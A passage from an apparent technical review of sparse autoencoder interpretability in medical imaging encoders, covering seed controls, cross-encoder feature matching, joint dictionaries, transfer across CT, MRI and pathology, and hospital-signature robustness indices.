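The rate in Li's experiments ranged from 20 to 79 per cent, so each study has to run its own seed control instead of relying on a published figure. The control has to use the same layer, dictionary size, sparsity, images and matching rule as the main comparison. Several seeds per encoder are better than two, because the rate varies from run to run. Random pairing gives the lower limit, which is the number of matches the rule would produce if the features were unrelated.

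A comparison of two hospitals needs a slightly different control. If researchers train one dictionary on each hospital's films, the dictionaries differ in their patients as well as their seeds, and even two samples of patients from the same hospital would give somewhat different features. Researchers should therefore also split one hospital's films at random into two halves and train a dictionary on each. The match rate between hospitals points to a difference between them only if it is clearly below the rate for the two halves.

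### Why cosine similarity fails between encoders

The numbers in an embedding have no fixed order or meaning that two encoders would share. Imagine that encoders A and B both represent the same three findings perfectly, with three numbers each:

| Finding | Direction in A | Direction in B |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Oedema | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Pacemaker | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |

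The two effusion directions have a cosine of 0. A's effusion direction is identical to B's pacemaker direction, so the Hungarian algorithm would match A's effusion with B's pacemaker, A's oedema with B's effusion, and A's pacemaker with B's oedema. All three matches are wrong, although each has a perfect score of 1.

With real encoders, cosine similarity is usually low for every pair of features from separately trained models. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. The cosine is undefined between BiomedParse and DINOv3 features because the two models' embeddings have different numbers of dimensions.

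Activation correlation avoids this problem by comparing when features fire. For example, both encoders might process six films, where films 1 and 2 show an effusion, films 3 and 4 oedema, and films 5 and 6 a pacemaker. The effusion features of A and B fire only on films 1 and 2, so their correlation is 1. A's effusion feature and B's pacemaker feature never fire together, and their correlation is −0.5. Pairing each feature with the one it correlates with most gives the correct matches here, without using the axes.

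Lan and colleagues paired their language model features in this way. The rule can assign several features to the same partner, and they removed those cases for their main results. Both models must also process the same units, so they compared only models that divide text into the same tokens. Comparing two image encoders requires patches that cover the same areas.

The method's results depend on the choice of images. If the films contain few pneumothoraces without a drain, a drain feature in one encoder will correlate strongly with a true pneumothorax feature in the other. If a finding appears in only five of 10,000 films, the correlation depends on those five. Matching features between modalities is harder because no image is both a CT and an MRI. Researchers would need both scans of the same patients, aligned slice by slice, and a patient may still have changed between scans.

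If a study matches encoders by activation correlation, its seed control must also use activation correlation. Li's rates are based on cosine similarity, so they cannot serve as the reference for such a study.

### One dictionary for several models

Three recent methods train a single dictionary on several encoders at once, instead of matching features afterwards. Each feature, such as feature 279, is intended to stand for the same concept in every encoder.

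Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each model its own way into a shared list of 6,144 features and its own way out. At each training step, they picked one model $i$ at random, converted its embeddings into feature activations $Z^{(i)}$, and used those activations to rebuild the embeddings $A^{(j)}$ of every model $j$, including $i$ itself. The loss adds up all the errors:

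$$\sum_j \lVert A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)} D^{(j)} \rVert_F$$

where $D^{(j)}$ holds the feature directions for model $j$. A feature lowers this loss most if it helps to predict all the models. The three models were DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, a vision transformer that had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The SAE also learned from ImageNet.

More than 1,000 of the features fired about equally often in all three models. This is weak evidence of agreement, since a feature can fire equally often in two models without ever firing on the same patch. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured co-firing, the share of a feature's firings in one model that coincide with firings in both of the others. This share was 0.34 for SigLIP, 0.33 for ViT and 0.27 for DINOv2. It was above 0.5 for roughly the hundred most important features.

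They conclude that the most important features are also the most universal, but this partly follows from the definitions. Importance depends on a feature's average activation, and a feature that fires often has both a higher average and more chances to co-fire. Some features appeared in only one model. DINOv2 had features for converging perspective lines that the other two lacked, and SigLIP had one that responded to both star shapes and printed words or letters.

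Nothing in this design forces the models to use the same features for the same image. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) adds that constraint. For each image, it sums the scores that all the models give each feature and selects the 64 features with the highest totals, out of 8,192. Every model has to use those 64, although each keeps its own activation strengths. A second term in the loss, cross-reconstruction, requires each model's activations to rebuild the other models' embeddings. The models were DINOv2 and CLIP's separate image and text encoders, and the data were about 1.7 million training images from Open Images, which come with object labels.

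To measure agreement, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test images that activated a feature most strongly in one model and counted their object labels. They did the same for another model and compared the two counts on a scale from 0 (no labels in common) to 1 (identical counts).

| Choice of active features | Cross-reconstruction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all models | Yes | 0.80 |
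| Shared by all models | No | 0.73 |
| Separate for each model | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separate for each model | No | 0.17 |

A universal SAE trained on the same data scored 0.22. In the last row of the table, which has neither shared features nor cross-reconstruction, the three dictionaries are independent, so feature 279 in one has no connection to feature 279 in another. The score in that row, 0.17, is therefore roughly what chance produces, and 0.22 and 0.26 are only a little better.

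The scores of 0.73 and 0.80 have a different problem, because the shared choice also applies to the test images. If DINOv2's scores are high enough to select feature 279 on 200 images, and all 200 show cats, CLIP's version of the feature can be active only on those images. Its 50 strongest images will therefore show cats even if CLIP's own scores are noise. Replacing one model with an untrained network would show how much agreement the shared choice creates by itself.

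The agreement also came with slightly worse detection of objects. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues looked for the single feature that best detected each of 432 kinds of object. The loss was between 0.49 and 0.53 for the independent dictionaries and between 0.54 and 0.56 for SPARC, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.69. All runs used the same seed, so the results do not show how much these numbers vary between seeds.

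Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, went further by having the models share feature directions. A fixed random projection first converts each embedding from every model to 768 numbers. One encoder layer turns these into 6,144 features with at most 32 active, and a learned gate divides each feature between a shared dictionary and a private one for each model. The loss directly rewards the models for activating the same shared features on the same patch. They used ImageNet with DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, and in further tests added ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a very different architecture.

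The shared dictionary alone explained 54 per cent of the variance in the embeddings, and the shared and private dictionaries together explained 60 per cent. A separate SAE for each model explained 71 per cent. Zhu and Luo compare the 54 per cent with 41 per cent for SPARC and 20 per cent for the universal SAE. But those two methods reconstructed one model's embeddings from another model's activations, whereas the gated dictionary reconstructed each model's embeddings from those same embeddings, which is much easier.

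Retrieval is a better test of agreement. Zhu and Luo took the shared part of an image's embedding from one model and searched for its closest match among those from another model, without further training. With all four models and 5,000 photographs, the same image came first in 3 per cent of searches, compared with about 0.02 per cent by chance, and was in the top ten in 11 per cent. The shared dictionary captures something common to the models, but usually not enough to identify the image.

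### Was the agreement there before training?

All three methods reward agreement during training, so high agreement afterwards does not show that the encoders already had matching features. Some of the reported results do provide evidence about whether they did.

Zhu and Luo trained a single linear layer to match images across models, using the projected embeddings without any SAE and, separately, the output of each method. With the plain embeddings, the correct image came first 96 per cent of the time. The figure was 99 per cent with the gated dictionary, 91 per cent with the universal SAE and 47 per cent with SPARC. The encoders therefore already contained most of the information needed to match images, in a form that a linear layer could use. The gated dictionary's small lead may come partly from averaging the different models' reconstructions before matching.

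Matching images is easier than matching features. Two encoders could both recognise a chest film by its exposure, printed side marker and rib shape without sharing a feature for any disease.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each model and used the Hungarian algorithm to match its features with those of the universal SAE. The features can be compared by cosine similarity because the universal SAE has a set of directions in each model's own embedding space. At a threshold of 0.5, 38 per cent of the features matched for ViT, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 23 per cent for SigLIP, compared with none for random vectors. So these shared features also emerge when an SAE is trained on one model alone. The features that co-fired most often had closer counterparts, with an average cosine of 0.65 for DINOv2.

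Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that the remaining features are shared concepts that separate training may miss. But even two SAEs trained separately on the same model, with different seeds, would not match perfectly. Without their match rate under the same rule, we can't tell how much joint training changed the features. If the two SAEs matched on only 40 per cent of features, the 38 per cent rate for ViT would mean that joint training had changed almost nothing, whereas if they matched on 90 per cent, it would mean that joint training had produced a largely new dictionary.

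Different vision models can also share some features when no joint training rewards agreement. According to Thasarathan and colleagues, Dravid and colleagues (2023) found "Rosetta neurons", which are individual neurons in different models whose activations correlate on the same regions of an image.

A stricter test would be to train a separate dictionary for each encoder, pair the features by activation correlation on one set of images, and check the pairs on another set in which concepts that usually occur together appear separately. For a joint dictionary, researchers could measure how much agreement comes from the method itself by training it a second time with the images shuffled, so that it has to predict one model's embedding of a bus from another model's embedding of a cat.

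### What photographs leave open

Every experiment described here on image encoders used natural photographs. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories look very different, so encoders that distinguish them are likely to represent the same objects. Chest films from different patients look much more alike, and the difference that matters may be a faint line at the edge of one lung. High agreement on cats and buses is therefore weak evidence that two medical encoders would agree on that line. With the universal SAE, agreement between models was highest for features that were active often, while many findings of clinical interest are rare.

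Even switching from one kind of photograph to another reduced the share of variance a dictionary explained, and the size of the drop depended on the encoder. When Thasarathan and colleagues applied their ImageNet dictionary to photographs of celebrities, the share fell from 59 to 45 per cent for ViT and from 61 to 52 per cent for SigLIP, but only from 77 to 75 per cent for DINOv2.

Anatomy features might match more often across medical encoders than across these models, because normal anatomy looks much the same on every chest film, but that would not show whether disease features match. A medical study should therefore report match rates separately for anatomy, devices and findings, each with its own seed control. The extra runs take little time. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained their dictionary for three models from stored embeddings in under 25 minutes on one H100 processor, so a group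 with similar hardware and stored embeddings could train dictionaries from five seeds in an afternoon.

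## Transfer tests of features from medical encoders

Researchers have tested medical features in two ways. Some apply an existing dictionary to images from a new source, which can show whether a feature keeps its meaning. Others repeat the whole procedure on a second encoder and check whether the new features are as interpretable as the originals. This second test shows only that the procedure works on more than one encoder, which could be true even if the two dictionaries shared no features.

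### One procedure, several encoders

The main evidence on CT and MRI comes from Wesp and colleagues. They cut 1,844 scans (1,228 CT and 616 MRI) from 10 institutions into 909,873 slices and held out all scans from three institutions for testing. They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the embeddings of BiomedParse, DINOv3 and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights, using 32 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity for each.

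To compare the dictionaries, they scored how cleanly each feature stood for one piece of anatomy. The dataset records which of 121 organs are visible in each slice. For a feature $f$, they took the ten slices that activated it most strongly and calculated

$$M(f) = C(f)\,S(f), \qquad S(f) = 1-\frac{H(p)}{\log 121}$$

The coherence $C$ measures how similar the ten slices are. For each pair of slices, it divides the number of organs visible in both by the number visible in either, then averages over all pairs. If one slice shows the liver, spleen and stomach and another shows the liver, spleen and left kidney, they share two of four organs, which gives 0.5. The specificity $S$ is high if the slices contain few different organs. It depends on the entropy $H$ of $p$, the distribution of organ counts over the ten slices. Wesp and colleagues call the product monosemanticity, a term for a feature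 having a single meaning.

Each dictionary's score is the average for its ten best features. The ranges below cover the 32 dictionaries for each encoder.

| Encoder | Monosemanticity | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.649–0.841 |
| BiomedParse | 0.036–0.394 | 0.890–0.941 |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.038–0.202 | 0.587–0.915 |

DINOv3 had the cleanest features, although its developers did not design it for medical images. The best BiomedParse dictionary scored about twice as high as the best one from random weights, so training helped. But poor settings can cancel that benefit, as the worst BiomedParse dictionary scored no better than the worst random one.

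The gap between DINOv3 and BiomedParse is harder to interpret because the score also depends on how crowded the slices are. A feature scores 0.71 if all ten slices show exactly the same four organs, but only 0.40 if they show the same 18, although it is just as consistent. BiomedParse may have had equally good features for more crowded parts of the body. The ten best features are also weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. In the two dictionaries that Wesp and colleagues selected for closer study, 2,610 BiomedParse features and 2,361 DINOv3 features at the deepest level were more coherent than randomly chosen slices, so BiomedParse was slightly ahead by that count.

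A feature's ten slices can easily be more coherent than randomly chosen slices, because each scan has almost 500 slices and the formula doesn't require the ten to come from different patients. Ten neighbouring slices from one patient would show nearly the same organs whatever the feature responded to. The random-weight control is a better comparison, since an untrained network should also give neighbouring slices similar embeddings. No dictionary trained on that network's embeddings scored above 0.202.

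BiomedParse also did worse than DINOv3 in the test of automatic descriptions. The judging model picked the right description for 70 of BiomedParse's 100 cleanest features, compared with 83 for DINOv3 and about 20 expected by chance. The wrong descriptions came from other features chosen at random, so many of them probably named a different part of the body. The judging model could then easily pick even a vague description such as "abdomen" over "knee" and "skull".

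These results support the claim that SAEs can find recognisable anatomy in two different scan encoders. They do not show that the encoders share features, because Wesp and colleagues left matching the two dictionaries to future work. The researchers also do not report what any feature means at each hospital, though they used images from the three held-out institutions to test image search. Searches using only an image's five most active features found images whose average similarity to it was 98 per cent of that achieved with the full embeddings for BiomedParse, and 93 per cent for DINOv3. But similarity was measured in the encoder's own embedding space, so if an encoder groups images by scanner, finding another image from the same scanner counts as a success.

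The dataset also excludes pathological cases, and a feature that reliably fires on healthy livers might fail on a liver full of metastases. No clinician checked the features.

An early pathology study made a similar comparison and found that the specialised encoder did better. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared PLUTO, a tissue encoder from PathAI, with a DINO encoder of matching design trained on everyday photographs. The study applied the same SAE method to both and looked for features whose activation correlated with the number of cells of each type in a patch. The best correlations in PLUTO were 0.70 for plasma cells and 0.63 for lymphocytes, while DINO had no comparable features.

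The two encoders had the same design, so the difference must come from their training. The plasma cell feature is a clinical feature that did not reappear in the second model. This is compatible with the result for DINOv3, because DINOv3 is a later and more capable general encoder, and telling organs apart on a scan is a different task from recognising cell types. Together, the two studies suggest that whether a general encoder can replace a medical one depends on the concept.

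### Good reconstruction from poor features

The best dictionary from a random-weight network explained more variance than any DINOv3 dictionary, so choosing by reconstruction alone would have favoured an untrained network over DINOv3, the encoder with the cleanest features.

A dictionary can reconstruct embeddings perfectly with features that are of little use. Suppose an effusion adds (1, 0) to an embedding and a pacemaker adds (0, 1). The ideal dictionary has one feature for each. Another dictionary might have the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It can rebuild a film with an effusion as half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), and a film with a pacemaker as half of (1, 1) plus half of (−1, 1). If both are present, (1, 1) is enough. The feature (1, 1) is active on all three films, so an auditor cannot tell from it which finding is present. Reconstruction error cannot rule out this dictionary,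 because it is zero in every case. The sparsity requirement does discourage it, because it uses two features for a film with one finding, where the ideal dictionary uses one.

Classification results can also look better than they are when they include performance that guessing would achieve. Wesp and colleagues report that ten BiomedParse features recover 87.8 per cent of the full embeddings' performance at recognising anatomy. If this is a ratio of AUROCs, guessing would already recover 55 per cent, because its AUROC is 0.5 and the full embeddings' is 0.907. The best random-weight dictionary would recover 72 per cent. Measured from the level of guessing, the ten features would recover about 73 per cent of the full embeddings' improvement over guessing.

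When a hospital tests a dictionary on its own scans, a sharp fall in explained variance is a warning that the new embeddings differ from the old ones. Even if explained variance stays high, the features still need testing against labelled images.

### One liver feature or two

A dictionary trained on both CT and MRI can represent the liver with a single feature that fires in both modalities, or with one feature for CT and another for MRI. An automatic naming system may call all of these features "liver". The figures below are invented to show how to tell the two cases apart.

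| Feature labelled "liver" | Fires on CT slices with a liver | Fires on MRI slices with a liver |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | 90% | 85% |
| CT feature | 90% | 3% |
| MRI feature | 2% | 88% |

Only the shared feature means the same thing on CT and MRI, provided that it also stays inactive on slices without a liver. Suppose an auditor finds on CT that a model wrongly relies on the liver, and masks the feature labeled "liver". If that feature responds only on CT, the model's behavior on MRI will not change.

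Sparsity can push a dictionary towards a separate feature for each combination of organ and modality. If an encoder represents an abdominal CT slice as a "liver" direction plus a "CT" direction, a dictionary with separate organ and modality features needs two active features for the slice. A combined "liver on CT" feature needs only one, which leaves room for another active feature. Covering 121 organs in two modalities takes 242 combined features instead of 123 separate ones, but a dictionary of 8,192 has enough room for them.

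The best evidence on what happens in practice is a single search by Wesp and colleagues for an axial abdominal CT of an elderly patient. A language model picked features whose descriptions matched the request, and the system looked for images on which those features were active. With DINOv3, the language model found three features specific to abdominal CT, and the search returned the right kind of slice. With BiomedParse, no abdominal feature was limited to one modality, so the language model chose features with mixed CT and MRI descriptions, and the search returned chest images.

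The mixed features failed for search, but an abdominal feature that fires on both CT and MRI would be a success for transfer between modalities. The three DINOv3 features could never carry over to MRI. However, the BiomedParse search got the anatomy wrong as well as the modality, so its features were probably muddled rather than truly shared. The difference may come from the dictionaries rather than the encoders. The selected DINOv3 dictionary used about 40 active features per slice and the BiomedParse one about 160, and greater sparsity favors combining organ and modality in one feature. The difference in sparsity could also account for some of the gap between 83 and 70 correct descriptions.

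Wesp and colleagues already have the data to test whether their features carry over between modalities. Their monosemanticity score is calculated without regard to modality, so a liver feature shared across modalities and a CT-only one can score the same. But each slice is labelled with its modality and organ, so the researchers could fill in the table above for every feature. They should also vary how they convert scans to greyscale. They used 38 settings for CT, depending on the type of study, so the same liver looks different in a chest scan and an abdominal scan. A feature named "abdominal CT" may respond partly to that setting, which another hospital could choose differently.

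Pathology has an actual count for a related question. Le and colleagues trained their dictionary on tissue with two kinds of stain. Haematoxylin and eosin (H&E) colours general tissue structure, while immunohistochemistry (IHC) uses antibodies to colour a chosen protein. This is a change of preparation and not of imaging modality, but it also makes the same tissue look very different. For each of the 3,072 features, they looked at the 100 patches that activated it most strongly:

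- 8.0 per cent of features had patches with both stains, including features for large cancer cells and tissue folds.
- 12.2 per cent had only H&E patches.
- 47.2 per cent had only IHC patches.

The remaining third fell into none of these groups. About one in eight of the classified features was shared. This fraction could be too high, because a single patch with the other stain may have been enough for a feature to count as shared. It could also be too low, because a feature might fire on lymphocytes with both stains but more strongly with IHC, so that IHC patches fill all 100 places. Still, the count suggests that training one dictionary on varied images mostly produces features tied to one kind of image.

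*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, July 2026) uses "modality" to distinguish images from text, although its title appears to address this report's question directly. CT and MRI, by contrast, both reach an encoder as images. Liao, Yang and Wei study Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model. They use one dictionary for both image patches and words, and ask whether a feature has the same meaning in both. The closest medical equivalent would be a feature that fires on an effusion in an X-ray and on the word "effusion" in the report.

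Their method groups neighbouring patches that the model treats as related, then adds two terms to the training loss. One encourages features to specialise in different regions, and the other encourages each feature to cover the whole of its region. At one layer, the average overlap between features and image regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is perfect. At another, the share of features that a language model judged to have consistent meanings in images and text rose by 4.3 per cent. These gains are small, and none of the evidence concerns scans. In another example of good reconstruction hiding a problem, the paper's dictionaries explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, but an ordinary SAE could still have a park bench feature that also fired on grass.

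Someone could adapt the idea to CT and MRI by adding a term to the training objective that rewards a feature for covering the same organ in both scans of one patient. As with the joint dictionaries for photographs, this would partly build in any agreement on the training patients, so the test would have to use other patients and a dictionary trained without that term.

### A finished dictionary on new images

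The plasma cell result from Le and colleagues is also a small transfer test. They trained the dictionary on 1.1 million patches from PLUTO's training data and measured the correlations on public slides of breast, lung and prostate tissue that they had not used to train the dictionary. The best plasma cell feature correlated at less than 0.1 with the other cell types, so it was not just responding to crowded tissue.

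Correlations were weaker for the other cell types. The best feature for cancer cells reached 0.37 and the best for fibroblasts 0.21, which accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in fibroblast counts. Another PathAI model, not pathologists, produced the counts, so an error common to both models would look like agreement. Le and colleagues also report that biologically relevant features emerge on a dataset from outside the training domain. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* (2025), repeats this claim but adds that SAEs still do not give every feature a single meaning.

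The broadest test of this kind is in blood cells. *CytoSAE* (Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues, 2025) trained a dictionary of 49,152 features on images of 41,906 single cells of 18 types from blood smears, using DinoBloom-B, a foundation model for blood cells, as the encoder. It then applied the dictionary to four other collections: two further sets of blood cells, 171,373 bone marrow cells, and blood cells from 189 people who either had one of four genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia or were healthy donors.

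For each feature, Dasdelen and colleagues gathered the images from all five collections that activated it most strongly. A specialist with about 15 years of experience then reviewed 50 features and judged that all 50 stood for a meaningful concept. One feature, for example, activated on the large granules of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, and on similar granules in bone marrow.

This is encouraging, but the 50 features came from the roughly 2,900 (about 6 per cent of the dictionary) with the strongest average activation. The researchers did not check weaker features, which they say mostly reflected background or diffuse signals. More importantly, the specialist judged whether each feature was meaningful, which is easier than judging whether it meant the same thing in every collection. The researchers assessed that consistency only by eye. One of their example features represents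 a neutrophil, another white blood cell, among tightly packed red cells. How tightly red cells are packed depends partly on how a laboratory spreads the smear, so this feature might well miss the same neutrophil on a slide from elsewhere.

A reviewer of the paper asked what share of eosinophils activated the granule feature and how often it fired on other cells. Dasdelen and colleagues replied that some eosinophils lack prominent granules and that other cells can have them, so counting false positives by cell type might mislead. They suggested comparing activations with experts' granularity scores instead. They are right that cell type is an imperfect label for granularity, but the feature's sensitivity and false-positive rate remain unknown in all five collections. Cell types could still provide a rough check. If the feature fired on 80 per cent of eosinophils in one collection and 30 per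 cent in another, the difference would need explaining, even if some eosinophils lack granules.

The features did less well on a more specific test. The researchers picked the 50 features most characteristic of each of two leukaemia subtypes, and experts judged whether each feature showed something a specialist would recognise as typical of that subtype. This was true of 32 of the 50 features for the subtype with the CBFB::MYH11 gene fusion, but only 10 of the 50 for the subtype with the PML::RARA fusion. The remaining features may reflect signs of disease that specialists do not use, or differences between patients that are unrelated to the subtype. A classifier trained on the feature counts identified the subtypes about as well as an earlier deep learning model. But it was trained on counts from these same patients, so its success does not show that the features kept their original meanings.

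In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) present PICASSO, which tests what features do inside a classifier on new images. They trained a dictionary of 40,960 features on Virchow2 embeddings of more than 120 million tissue patches from 32 cancer types, all from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. Two pathologists named features by looking at the patches that most strongly activated each one and at generated images that showed how the tissue changed as the feature's activation rose.

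The researchers then applied the dictionary to CAMELYON16, a set of lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals, and trained a classifier to detect breast cancer metastases. Masking the five most influential features reversed the classifier's decision in more than 80 per cent of the images it had classified as tumour. The most influential feature fired on sheets of large tumour cells, which a pathologist would also look for. This shows that the classifier depends on recognisable features in this dataset. To show that it uses them consistently, the researchers would need to measure its dependence on each feature in two places, for example by ranking the features separately for each hospital.

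Kim and colleagues checked the tumour feature against the activity of many genes, a measure that does not rely on anyone's reading of the images. They compared the two at 18,582 spots in lymph node samples from four patients. The strongest correlation, 0.49, was with PIGR, a gene involved in transporting antibodies across epithelial tissue. Breast cancer arises from epithelial tissue, so this correlation fits the feature's name. But four patients are too few to show much about how the feature would behave in others.

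In another experiment, the researchers simulated a change in the data between training and use. They trained a classifier on data in which tissue folds, a preparation fault, appeared mainly with normal tissue, and tested it on data in which folds appeared with tumours. Sensitivity was 0.990 on the biased validation data and 0.612 on the test data. Masking five tissue-fold features raised test sensitivity to 0.950 without retraining. The features evidently still represented folds well enough to be useful, although the change was artificial and far more extreme than hospitals are likely to see. Sensitivity would also rise if masking simply made the classifier label more tissue as tumour, so the false-positive rate is needed to interpret the result.

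PICASSO also shows that features within one dictionary can share a name. Five features corresponded to folds. In a model that predicts mutations of the EGFR gene in lung cancer, the two most influential features both showed tumour cells bulging into the spaces inside glands, a pattern called hobnailing. But one correlated most strongly with immune genes and the other with genes typical of epithelial cells. If a study of another encoder found a single hobnailing feature, readers could not tell from its name which of these two it matched, if either.

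Kim and colleagues' method works on any embedding, so it generalises across pathology encoders, as they say, but they built a dictionary only for Virchow2. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) masked scanner-related features in another tissue encoder, and they too leave the comparison of encoders to future work. Kim and colleagues have computed embeddings from two more encoders, UNI2 and GigaPath, for their classification tasks. They could train a dictionary on each and check whether a tumour feature found in one encoder has a counterpart in the others that fires on the same patches.

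## Observations across hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from those sources, but 0.815 on films from Indiana University. A network could also identify a film's hospital system more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Knowing the source helps predict pneumonia, because 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai films showed it, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH films. Ranking films by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

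A feature could also detect the hospital instead of pneumonia. If it fired on every Mount Sinai film and on no NIH film, it would have a sensitivity of about 92 per cent for pneumonia on the combined collection and a false-positive rate of about 20 per cent. Someone who saw only those figures might accept it as a rough pneumonia feature. On the Indiana films, it would probably fire on nearly all or nearly none.

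The network in that study was trained on pneumonia labels, so recognizing the hospital could help it predict them. Researchers have since found hospital signatures in encoders trained without diagnostic labels, mostly in pathology.

### The Robustness Index

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) introduced a measure of how strongly an encoder groups images by hospital. For each tissue patch, they found its nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar embeddings. They counted how many neighbours shared the patch's biological class and how many shared its hospital, then totalled each count over all patches and divided the first total by the second.

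For example, a tumour patch from hospital A might have these ten neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 4 | 2 |
| Normal tissue | 3 | 1 |

Six of the patch's neighbours share its class and seven share its hospital, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86. A value below 1 means the hospital has more influence than biology on which patches are close together.

The later benchmark PathoROB uses a different formula. According to *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), it leaves out neighbours from the same physical sample and counts only the two informative kinds: same class from another hospital ($SO$) and another class from the same hospital ($OS$).

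$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

In the example, this is 2/(2+3), or 0.40. The four tumour patches from hospital A are not counted, because they would be close by whether the encoder responded to the tumour or to the hospital. On the same set of neighbours, both versions always rank the two influences the same way, and 1 on the old scale corresponds to 0.5 on the new one.

### What the scores show

De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each model, they looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch and divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its medical centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, meaning that its neighbours matched more often on cancer type than on centre. Simple classifiers trained on the embeddings predicted the centre with an accuracy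 of roughly 93 per cent or more for all ten models.

In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 20 foundation models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. They found robustness deficits in every model on this benchmark, called PathoROB. Scores in the 2025 version ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), and models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69).

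*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports PathoROB scores for four of the same encoders. The table compares these scores with the original ones. The last column comes from de Jong and colleagues.

| Encoder | Original index | PathoROB index | Centre predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.470 | 99.3% |
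| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.757 | 96.0% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.815 | 93.2% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.861 | 95.7% |

Virchow2 has the best score on both versions, yet a classifier can identify the hospital from its embeddings in more than 95 per cent of cases. A high index therefore means that biology has more influence on which embeddings are neighbours, but the embeddings may still contain almost all the information that identifies the hospital. An SAE trained on Virchow2 could easily learn features for that information.

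UNI2-h and Virchow fall below the break-even point on the original index and well above it on PathoROB. Since the two formulas agree on any one set of neighbours, the difference must come from the images, the classes or the choice of neighbours. The original test asked encoders to group patches by organ, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that some randomly chosen patches may not contain enough information to identify it. Differences between hospitals can then outweigh differences between organs because the organ is too hard to identify. The index therefore describes an encoder on a particular task, and a hospital interested in lymphocytes can't assume that a score based on cancer types applies.

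On the original collection, even embeddings made of random noise would score about 1 on the index, better than nine of the ten foundation models. The five cancer types and the five centres happen to have matching numbers of patches, so a noise embedding would have, on average, as many neighbours of the same class as of the same centre. Noise contains no hospital signature but is useless for diagnosis, so comparisons of encoders should include diagnostic accuracy as well as the index.

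Hospital signatures lead to wrong diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours, then checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from when breast was classified as colon or colon as breast. With five centres for each cancer, one in five of these neighbours should share the patch's centre by chance. For Phikon-v2's closest neighbours, more than 95 per cent did. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the PathoROB researchers work, describes a clearly malignant patch that a model confidently labelled normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

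### A low index with good features, and the reverse

The PathoROB index compares whole embeddings, so it can be 0 even when a feature, which depends on one direction, works perfectly across hospitals. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and tumour adds 1 to the first while hospital B adds 2 to the second. A tumour patch from hospital A is then at a distance of 1 from normal tissue in A and 2 from tumours in B. For neighbourhoods that do not reach as far as hospital B, the index is 0, but a feature based only on the first number still separates tumour from normal tissue perfectly at both hospitals.

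Now suppose hospital B adds 0.6 to the first number and nothing to the second. Tumours in the two hospitals are 0.6 apart, closer than tumour and normal tissue within one hospital, so the index is a perfect 1 in small neighbourhoods. But a feature that fires above 0.5 fires on every normal patch from hospital B.

A real encoder probably falls between these cases. De Jong and colleagues think it unlikely that hospital directions are exactly perpendicular to biological ones, partly because different centres treat different patients. If they are right, at least some tumour features will shift with the hospital, but the index cannot be used to tell which ones. It still helps in judging how far results from a single dictionary generalise. Kim and colleagues built PICASSO on Virchow2, one of the most robust encoders on PathoROB, so their favourable results with tumour features may not hold for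 a dictionary built on the less robust Phikon-v2.

### Retraining only the classifier

When a model does worse at a new hospital, the encoder may have lost the relevant information, or the classifier on top of it may be misusing it. In *DALE-CT*, Damron, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities separately for chest CT. They froze each encoder, trained a classifier for 18 abnormalities on the public collection CT-RATE, and applied it unchanged to a second collection, RAD-ChestCT. They then trained a new classifier on RAD-ChestCT scans with the same frozen encoder. The table gives the average AUROC over the abnormalities.

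| Encoder | CT-RATE | RAD-ChestCT, old classifier | RAD-ChestCT, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALE-CT-2S | 0.825 | 0.625 | 0.739 |
| DALE-CT-0-L | 0.816 | 0.628 | 0.757 |
| DINOv2, adapted to CT | 0.795 | 0.625 | 0.755 |
| COLIPRI-CRM | 0.848 | 0.747 | 0.798 |

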